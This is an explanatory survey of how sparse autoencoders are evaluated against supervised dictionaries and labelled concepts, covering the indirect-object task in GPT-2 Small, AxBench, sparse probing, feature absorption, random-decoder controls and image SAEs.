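A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the right next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the book. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on prompts made from 216 names and a range of places and objects. The model's top prediction was correct for 91% of the prompts, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one for 99%.

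Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the name that occurs twice) and the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues took these attributes from a study by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who had traced the task to 26 of the network's attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others pass on that name and its position. Heads called name movers then exclude the repeated name and copy the remaining one to the end of the sentence.

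### An activation as a sum of vectors

A supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. It approximates the activation *a* for a prompt *p* as the average activation over all prompts plus three of these vectors:

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\mathrm{IO}} + u_{\mathrm{S}} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}}$$

To find the vector for "the indirect object is Mary", Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all prompts with that property and subtracted the overall average. Suppose an attention head outputs only two numbers, with an overall average of (1, 2). If the average is (3, 1) when the indirect object is Mary, Mary's vector is (2, −1). Suppose John's vector as the subject is (0, 1), and the vector for "indirect object first" is (1, 0). The dictionary then approximates the activation for the example sentence as

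$$(1,2) + (2,-1) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (4,2)$$

The real activation might be (4.1, 1.8). To change Mary to Mike, whose vector is (−1, 2), a researcher subtracts Mary's vector from the real activation and adds Mike's, which gives (1.1, 4.8). If the dictionary is good, the network should behave as if the sentence had begun "When Mike and John".

Averaging works here because the attributes vary independently. If Mary usually appeared with John, the average over Mary's prompts would include part of John's effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend least squares for most tasks. This method fits all the vectors together, so that their sums come as close as possible to the real activations.

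### Testing the list itself

The list could contain the wrong attributes, so Makelov and colleagues first checked whether the supervised vectors could stand in for the network's own activations. The network normally scores the right name about 3.3 higher than the repeated one. They replaced the activations of whole groups of heads with the dictionary's approximations and measured how much of this gap remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the overall average and the approximation's error. If the error contained anything useful for the task, the network would do better with it than with the average alone. The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests with just three vectors per prompt.

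Makelov and colleagues next tested control by swapping one vector for another to edit a single attribute, as in the example of Mary and Mike. They compared the network's next word with the word it produced when they inserted the activations from a real prompt with the new value. For edits to attributes other than the subject, the two words matched more than 80% of the time in every group of heads. Subject edits were hard to judge because the network often gave the same word without any edit. In a revised version of the paper under the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) also trained probes to read the attributes from the edited activations. The probes mostly found the new value for the edited attribute and the old values for the others.

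Makelov and colleagues tested the interpretability of the supervised vectors by splitting each name mover's attention into contributions from pairs of vectors. They could not use F1 for this because a supervised vector has an F1 of 1 for its own concept by construction. Most contributions were close to zero, and the larger ones mainly fitted the earlier account of the heads. Unexpectedly, one head suppressed attention to both names and used their order to choose between them.

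Some plausible lists failed. One described each prompt by its first, second and third names. These names determine all three original attributes, but the resulting dictionary approximated the network poorly, probably because a sum of separate vectors for the names can't represent which name is repeated. Another list had separate vectors for each name in each position. It worked, but its vectors largely reproduced those of the simpler list. Adding the gender usually associated with each name brought no improvement.

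### Scores for the sparse autoencoders

Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on 20,000 prompts from the task, using 1,024 latents to represent activations of 64 numbers. They trained another set on general web text, with 8,192 latents. The task SAEs approximated the activations clearly worse than the supervised dictionaries did, and the web-text SAEs were worse still.

For the control test, the researchers did not assume that an SAE had a latent for Mary. They let an algorithm choose which latents to exchange for each prompt. If *a* is the original activation and *a′* is the activation for the prompt with the new value, the algorithm looks for

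$$\min_{R,\,A}\;\Big\| a - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i u_i - a' \Big\|_2$$

The set *R* contains latents active in the original, which the edit removes, and *A* contains latents active in the target, which it adds. The vectors *u_i* are the latents' directions, and α and β are their strengths. *R* and *A* are limited to a few latents in total, because exchanging all of them would just replace one activation with the other. For the same reason, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the SAE's approximation each edit removed.

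Exchanging up to six latents in the task SAEs could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits with the web-text SAEs often required exchanging 32 or more latents and sometimes replaced nearly the whole approximation. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on the task with the latents' directions fixed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the web-text SAEs, so on this test the directions learned from web text were no more useful than random ones.

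The latents were easier to interpret than to use. Makelov and colleagues compared them with an extended list that included names in particular positions and groups of up to ten names, or 30 for the web-text SAEs. Many latents matched an entry well, and keeping only those with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the network's performance. The groups helped because some latents follow properties that the three attributes omit. For example, one web-text latent fired when the indirect object's name began with E, and in ordinary text it fired before words beginning with E.

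### Better results from newer designs

In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), the same researchers reported results more favourable to SAEs. They called their original selection method unfair, improved the training, and chose the SAEs whose edits brought activations closest to the target. Gated SAEs could then edit the order and the indirect object almost as well as the supervised vectors by exchanging only two latents. SAEs that keep exactly three latents active did even better in most cases. The revised paper also concludes that the newer designs are competitive with supervised dictionaries on this task.

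However, the researchers gave these SAEs considerable help. They trained the SAEs only on prompts from the task, chose the gated SAEs using pairs of prompts that differed in a listed attribute, and based the limit of three latents on the list. The editing algorithm also had access to the target activation and could use different latents for every prompt. Its edits were less accurate when it had to choose latents by their F1 for the attribute. The result shows that SAEs can learn useful directions without labels, but not that a researcher without the list could have found and used them.

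The revised paper includes two smaller tests. In one, GPT-2 Small had to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two latents of task SAEs matched the effect of inserting the real activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. The other test used a small model and SAEs trained on the same children's stories. The prompts said that a child loved an animal and a sport, and the researchers tried to change one of the two. Exchanging up to eight latents had less effect than the supervised vectors. SAEs trained on general text fell short even with a newer design.

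### Occlusion and over-splitting

Some of the mismatches fit a pattern that Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion, in which a stronger attribute hides a slightly weaker one. The activations that control one name mover's attention contain both the indirect object and the subject, and both affect the answer about equally. But the SAEs trained there found mostly indirect objects. The researchers tried a wide range of settings, with up to 8,192 latents and 100,000 prompts. The best SAE had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the names as indirect objects, but no SAE had one for more than 22 of the 216 names as subjects.

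The supervised dictionary helped explain the result. Its vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, so an SAE reduces its error more by representing indirect objects. To test this explanation, the researchers subtracted part of the indirect object's vector from every activation and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subjects the SAEs found.

Another test used artificial activations built from pairs of random vectors with the same difference in length. SAEs again found the longer vectors more easily when a match required an F1 of 0.9, but this advantage disappeared at lower thresholds. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage was large even at 0.5, so length may not fully explain it.

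The activations also encode the order of the names, which has only two values. The SAEs divided it among ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small group of prompts with the same order. These groups overlapped little and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. SAEs trained from different starting values or on different prompts produced groups that were more alike than chance would explain.

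A simple model suggests that the training loss itself can reward over-splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated points in two round clouds in 100-dimensional space. An SAE with two latents, one pointing to the centre of each cloud, would describe the clouds neatly. But an SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random latents had a lower loss for every sparsity penalty they tried, presumably because the extra latents help to reproduce the variation within each cloud. This held even in the limit of unlimited data, so more training data would not fix the problem.

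### Failure or another valid description

Makelov and colleagues accept that over-splitting is not necessarily a failure, because the best sparse description of the network may not include the order of the names. They work through several ways a dictionary could represent the same prompts, and the table shows how each would perform on two tests for the indirect object Mary. The F1 scores apply when every combination of names and order is equally common.

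| What the vectors represent | Best F1 for Mary | Exchanges needed to change Mary to Mike |
|---|---|---|
| Each name | 1.00 | 1 |
| Gender, plus a correction for each name | 1.00 | 2 |
| Pairs of names, with each name in two pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| Each full combination of names and order | 0.005 | 1, which replaces everything |

A latent for the pair "Mary or Anna" has a precision of only 0.5 for Mary, so it would score poorly in a strict comparison with single-name features. But two such latents together identify Mary exactly and allow a fairly precise edit. Makelov and colleagues think their original SAEs resembled this arrangement more than any of the others. The last dictionary would need about 93,000 latents. An edit using it can't change the name without also replacing the vector for everything else, so the researchers measured the size of each edit as well as its success.

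By this standard, over-splitting was the milder problem. Edits with the original task SAEs could still change the order of the names, even though nobody could say what the separate latents meant. Occlusion looks more like a real loss, because edits with the same SAEs failed to change the subject in the activations that control the name movers' attention.

The control test still depends on the list, because every target prompt changes an attribute that people chose. Makelov and colleagues recognize that such a test could be unfair, like judging a fish by how well it climbs trees. They accept this risk because their attributes first passed the tests on the network and are ones people would want to change.

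### An automatic search in other models

The method requires knowing which parts of a network handle each attribute, and for most tasks no earlier study has identified them. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) found these parts with an automatic search. Using 250 pairs of prompts, with each pair differing in one attribute, they estimated how much the answer would change if one attention head received another head's output from the altered prompt. They then built least-squares dictionaries for the heads with the largest effects.

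Venhoff and colleagues also avoided training an SAE for every head by using publicly available SAEs for the residual stream, the running total to which each head adds its output. They selected the active latents that pointed in a similar direction to a head's output and fitted them to that output.

On the original task, supervised dictionaries for GPT-2 Small scored above 0.95 on both approximation tests, where 1 is perfect, and more than 90% of their edits succeeded. The public SAEs could barely change the subject or the order, even with 16 exchanges. Venhoff and colleagues then used a task in which the network has to continue a repeated sequence of words, and included Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Supervised dictionaries again scored above 0.9 for approximation, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. For one group of heads in Gemma, 40% to 50% of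 the SAEs' edits succeeded with 16 exchanges. For the same heads with two exchanges, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases, and one with about 16,000 succeeded in 5%.

The supervised vectors had an advantage because the search selected places where the listed attributes had large effects. The SAEs also had to describe the output of single heads after being trained on the combined output of many components, which may explain some of the gap. The search removes the need for an earlier study of the network, but people still have to choose the attributes and write the prompts. Venhoff and colleagues used only ten names and three sentence templates for the original task.

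### Finding a concept and changing it alone

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a latent that detects one concept can be used to change that concept without affecting others. The researchers used a grammar to generate more than 380,000 sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Because a program wrote the sentences, every label was correct, and they could control how often two concepts occurred together.

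The test used several kinds of SAE trained on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents that predicted a concept predicted only one, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Probes on the original activations usually matched the concepts much better than any single latent.

Mueller and colleagues then took the latent that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its largest normal activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in every value. If Δ is the change in a value's log-odds, the selectivity of the latent for value *i* is

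$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

The sum covers only the values of the other three concepts, so a latent that changed nothing else would have an unlimited score. The table gives average scores for SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were weakly correlated. SSAEs are SAEs trained on the differences in activations between pairs of sentences.

| SAE design | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
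|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A score of 0.25 means the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. Since the sum covers seven to nine values, the average unwanted change is about half the size of the intended one. This is still far from the clean separation the correlations suggested. Some latents were much more selective than average.

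One possible explanation, which Mueller and colleagues take from earlier research, is that most latents that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. The test also changed only one latent for a concept that many latents share, and it measured the effect with probes rather than in the text the model would write.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an *R*² of at least 0.98. Because the latents barely interacted, interference between them does not explain the unwanted changes; each latent changed several concepts by itself.

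## Language models tested against long lists of named concepts

Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with supervised dictionaries on a few attributes of one kind of sentence. Two evaluations from early 2025 used hundreds of named concepts to compare SAEs with other ways of detecting a concept in a text or making a language model write about it. SAEs did worse than simple methods in both evaluations. In response, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, as Peng and colleagues recount.

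### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some concern a name, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others concern a whole text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, a probe predicted the answer from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of the text.

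The baselines were five kinds of classifier that used the original activations, from logistic regression (the linear probe with σ described earlier) to small neural networks. The SAE probes used public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone. They scored every probe by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5 regardless of how common the concept is.

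With several SAE probes for each task, one of them will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They chose the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. They then compared the two choices on separate test data to measure what a researcher would gain by having SAEs available.

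With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAE probes to help little when the training set was large and balanced. They then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, and in another test varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks. The researchers also tested label noise by flipping up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were then wrong too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

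SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

An earlier study of a single dataset had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 of their tasks. The share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baselines used only the last token. When the baselines also used every token, the share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE probes more text.

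### What a reconstruction leaves out

A probe on the original activations has an advantage over a probe on an SAE's latents, because the SAE computes its latents from those activations and loses some of the information in them. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance in the activations misses the other 15%. A single concept may account for far less than 1% of the variance, so an SAE can lose it completely and still reconstruct the activations well. SAEs are trained to reduce the total error, regardless of which concepts people want to detect.

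This argument only guarantees that the best possible classifier on the activations is at least as good as the best possible classifier on the latents. Researchers can't find the best possible classifier from 20 labelled examples. If one latent already follows the concept, they only need to identify it, whereas training a probe on the activations requires fitting thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that this advantage would outweigh the lost information when data were scarce or noisy. On average it did not, which suggests that few latents matched the listed concepts closely enough. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

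### 500 concepts from the SAEs' own labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a concept. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from descriptions that a language model had already written for the latents of public SAEs, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. Choosing concepts this way makes the SAEs' scores depend on the accuracy of the descriptions, even though it seems to favor the SAEs.

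For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that included it, and the Gemma model under test generated another 72 without it. The detection test used about 72 more texts, including some difficult ones that contained a related word in a different sense.

Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0. They chose the steering strength using half of the instructions for each concept and tested it on the other half.

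| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
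| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection comes from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used the training texts to pick a latent from the same dictionary, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. They acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss broader ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar error, in which a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

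A classifier that used only word counts did well on this test without looking inside the network. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in generated text. One likely source of bias is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a classifier could raise its score somewhat by learning to tell the two models' writing apart. That would help every method that used the training texts, but not an SAE latent chosen by its description.

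Methods that detected concepts well did not necessarily steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. Using the training texts to choose an SAE latent greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. This agrees with Mueller and colleagues' finding that latents matching one concept often change several. Prompting steered best, but developers train models like these to follow instructions, so responding to a request for a concept is the task they have been trained on most.

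### Labels from people's own tags

If poor descriptions caused much of the trouble, better labels should help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They counted a latent as firing on a post if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens, and matched latents to tags with a calibrated version of F1. Written with rates, it is

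$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}}$$

TPR is the share of posts with the tag on which the latent fires, FNR is the share on which it does not, and FPR is the share of posts without the tag on which it fires. The number π₀ is an assumed frequency, the same for every tag, so a latent no longer scores higher just because its concept is common. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which multiplies FPR by 999. A latent that fires on 60% of the tagged posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.46. If it fires on 1% of the others, it scores 0.10.

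They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each of 11 forums. When scored with AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original evaluation, but less well than prompting. Skipping the check on the latents' effects made only a modest difference, so agreement with people's tags was enough to find latents that influence what the model writes.

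The comparison with LoRA gives the SAEs an advantage, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that matched a latent best, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, whether or not they had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the old descriptions, so the tags may be easier concepts. The study shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but not that a researcher with a particular concept in mind will find one for it.

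SAEs have had other encouraging results for known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite 2025 studies that improved steering by selecting latents more carefully and that used SAEs to remove concepts from image generators. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a study in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related texts, but the probes used every token and every latent, while the baselines again used only one token.

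### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

An average score doesn't show which cases a latent misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept that a one-line program can label perfectly. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word and found the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's.

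No SAE matched the probes. One of the better latents, number 6510 in an SAE on the third layer, seemed to fire on words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent, number 1085, fired on "short" and its variants.

To find out which latent the model relied on, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with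 S".

This is feature absorption, which training rewards because it lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Suppose "starts with S" and the rest of the meaning of "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction can reconstruct that sum perfectly using two active latents, with activations that add up to 2. An SAE with a latent pointing along the sum can do the same with one active latent, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The general "starts with S" latent remains because it is useful for other words, but it doesn't activate on "short".

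Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

People usually name a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires. This can reveal false alarms but not misses, so latent 6510 looks accurate even though it fails to fire on "short". Finding that miss requires a label for every word, including words on which the latent is inactive. Feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, is easier to notice because a probe does much better with both latents than with either alone.

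Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of latents or how many were active did not solve the problem. The researchers warn against relying on single latents to detect something like deception.

More recent evidence suggests that making SAEs larger can help. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. They tested the SAEs on three hierarchies of known concepts, covering word prefixes, places and biological species. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on at least 88% of the words with each of four prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent activated on only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate latent now covered most of them.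 With 131,072 latents, a general latent for "a" activated on at least 93% of the words with each prefix, and each prefix also had its own latent.

The loss at intermediate sizes disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too tight a limit on active latents seems to have caused much of it. Across all three hierarchies, SAEs with at least 65,536 latents recovered both general and specific concepts best. Chanin and colleagues had tested SAEs of up to about 65,000 latents on single tokens inside language models, so it is not yet known whether larger SAEs would fill the gaps there too.

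### Three controls with random parts

Comparing SAEs with probes shows which method is better for a task, but not how much of an SAE's score depends on what it learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three controls, each of which restricts one part of the SAE to random values while the rest trains normally:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps its random starting direction. The SAE can learn only when each latent should fire, and how strongly.
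- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random. The SAE learns the thresholds and the directions.

In their test on artificial data, most SAE designs reconstructed the input well but recovered few of its 3,200 known directions. The designs differed more in an easier version, in which every feature was equally common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs, explained 67% of the variance but recovered three of the 3,200 directions.

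On real activations, the best control in each comparison scored close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can predict from a latent's description whether the latent fires on a text. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a named concept. In causal editing, the researchers try to change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

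The best control was not the same one each time, as the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
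| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No control matched the trained SAEs on everything. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the "short" latent affected spelling with a similarity of only 0.12 to the letter's direction. The soft-frozen SAE's success at editing is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough. With fully random directions, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

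The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss, because the frozen decoder achieved about seven-eighths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point to chance matches among tens of thousands of latents, the problem that led Klotz and colleagues to subtract an untrained SAE's score. Any test that picks the best latent for each concept on a list needs a similar control. In AxBench, for example, the latents chosen with training texts scored 0.917, but each was the best of about 16,000 candidates. Without a frozen SAE for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that score depends on the directions the SAE learned.

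### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that both evaluations used the wrong kind of task, because they supplied the concept in advance. A researcher who already wants to detect basketball players can label some examples and train a probe, or just prompt a language model. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that answer a question, such as which properties of a headline attract readers. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is as familiar as surprise.

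Their main evidence comes from an earlier study of hypothesis generation by the same five researchers, led by Rajiv Movva. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps. An SAE turns each text's embedding into a list of latent activations. A statistical model selects the few latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline or the party of a politician giving a speech. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that do not activate it, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

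According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases or using the embeddings without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. The same approach can compare language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained tables more often than a Qwen model's, by 38.1 points, and corrupted characters more often, by 35.4 points. Few people would have included corrupted characters in a list of writing styles, although the way the responses were collected could have caused them.

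Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind. One latent revealed wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, like the latent that Sharkey and colleagues report. Another distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. Both discoveries complicate the argument because, although nobody had specified either problem in advance, logistic regression on the original activations could also reveal them.

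The researchers already knew what to look for when they tried logistic regression, so this was easier than making the discovery without an SAE. Logistic regression also combines everything useful for the task into one direction, while an SAE gives researchers separate latents to examine. Kantamneni and colleagues accept this as a possible advantage of SAEs. This claim is narrower than saying other methods cannot find unknown concepts, and it fits the evidence better.

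### Checking a concept that no list contains

A discovered concept has no existing labels to compare it with, but people can create them once the concept has a name. Peng and colleagues suggest labelling the texts for the concept and testing whether those labels predict the outcome. To check the hypothesis about protests, a researcher would label headlines for whether they mention a protest and compare the clicks each group received. This step does not use the SAE, so gaps in its latents, like the one at "short", do not affect the result.

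The check should use texts that were not used to choose the latents. If a researcher tests 4,000 latents at the usual 5% significance level and none are related to the outcome, about 200 will still appear significant. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers who generate many hypotheses use statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. A concept can also predict an outcome because both depend on a third variable. The method in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* lets researchers account for such variables when selecting latents, but only those they think to include.

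A successful check supports a claim about the texts but provides little evidence about the network. If headlines about protests get more clicks, the hypothesis is true whether the latent that led to it was a real feature of the network or an accident of training. An SAE with random directions might also produce good hypotheses. Running the frozen controls through the same three steps would show how much the learned directions contribute.

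Researchers need to intervene on a network to support claims about it. In an example that Peng and colleagues take from Anthropic's research, a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line. The Anthropic researchers tested this explanation by changing the model's internal activity. They had to recognise "rabbit" when it appeared, but could do so without having put it on a list beforehand.

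Labelling new texts requires a description that a person or a language model can apply, so the method drops any latent without one at the naming step, even if that latent predicts the outcome well. The method can therefore reveal which familiar concepts matter, including ones no researcher would have thought to test, but it is poorly suited to the concepts for which Hewitt and colleagues want new words. The check also can't show how many useful concepts the SAE missed, because there is no complete list to compare them with.

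## Image features tested against annotated attributes and category trees

Researchers often judge image SAEs by indirect measures, such as reconstruction error, or by a few hand-picked images. Klotz and colleagues returned to Network Dissection's approach of checking against annotated images. They added a procedure that lets several latents match one concept, and a test that changes a single attribute of an image.

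The researchers studied two networks that turn a picture into a vector. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. The concepts came from two collections, CUB, which has 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape or belly pattern, and COCO, which has 80 everyday objects. For each collection, the researchers trained four designs of SAE with between 128 and 4,096 latents. Three of the designs activated 32 latents per picture, to match the average number of attributes on a bird.

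### Letting several latents share an attribute

One-to-one matching counts only the best single latent, so an attribute that the SAE has split among several latents gets a low score.

Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small group of latents for each attribute. They first pick the latent that best fits the labels, then remove the cases it covers from the target and pick the latent that best fits the rest. A latent that mostly repeats the first one scores badly, because the cases they share count as false alarms. The group fires when any of its members does (a logical OR). They stop adding latents when another would not raise the group's F1, or when the group reaches a maximum size, normally three.

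To choose each latent, the researchers recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision (*P*) than to recall (*R*):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Later latents can make up for low recall, but under an OR rule nothing can cancel a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird pictures show a striped belly, and the SAE has divided the attribute by kind of bird. The procedure might go as follows:

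| Latent considered | Pictures it fires on | New cases covered | F1 of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped songbirds | 50 | 45 | 0.60 |
| Striped hawks | 40 | 35 | 0.84 |
| Striped backs | 30 | 10 | 0.82 |

The third latent adds 10 correct pictures but 20 false alarms, so the procedure leaves it out and stops at 0.84. Choosing the latents with the best individual scores could have added a second songbird latent before the one for hawks. In one SAE with 2,048 latents, groups of ten chosen that way scored 0.16 on the everyday objects after a correction for chance, while the greedy procedure scored 0.40.

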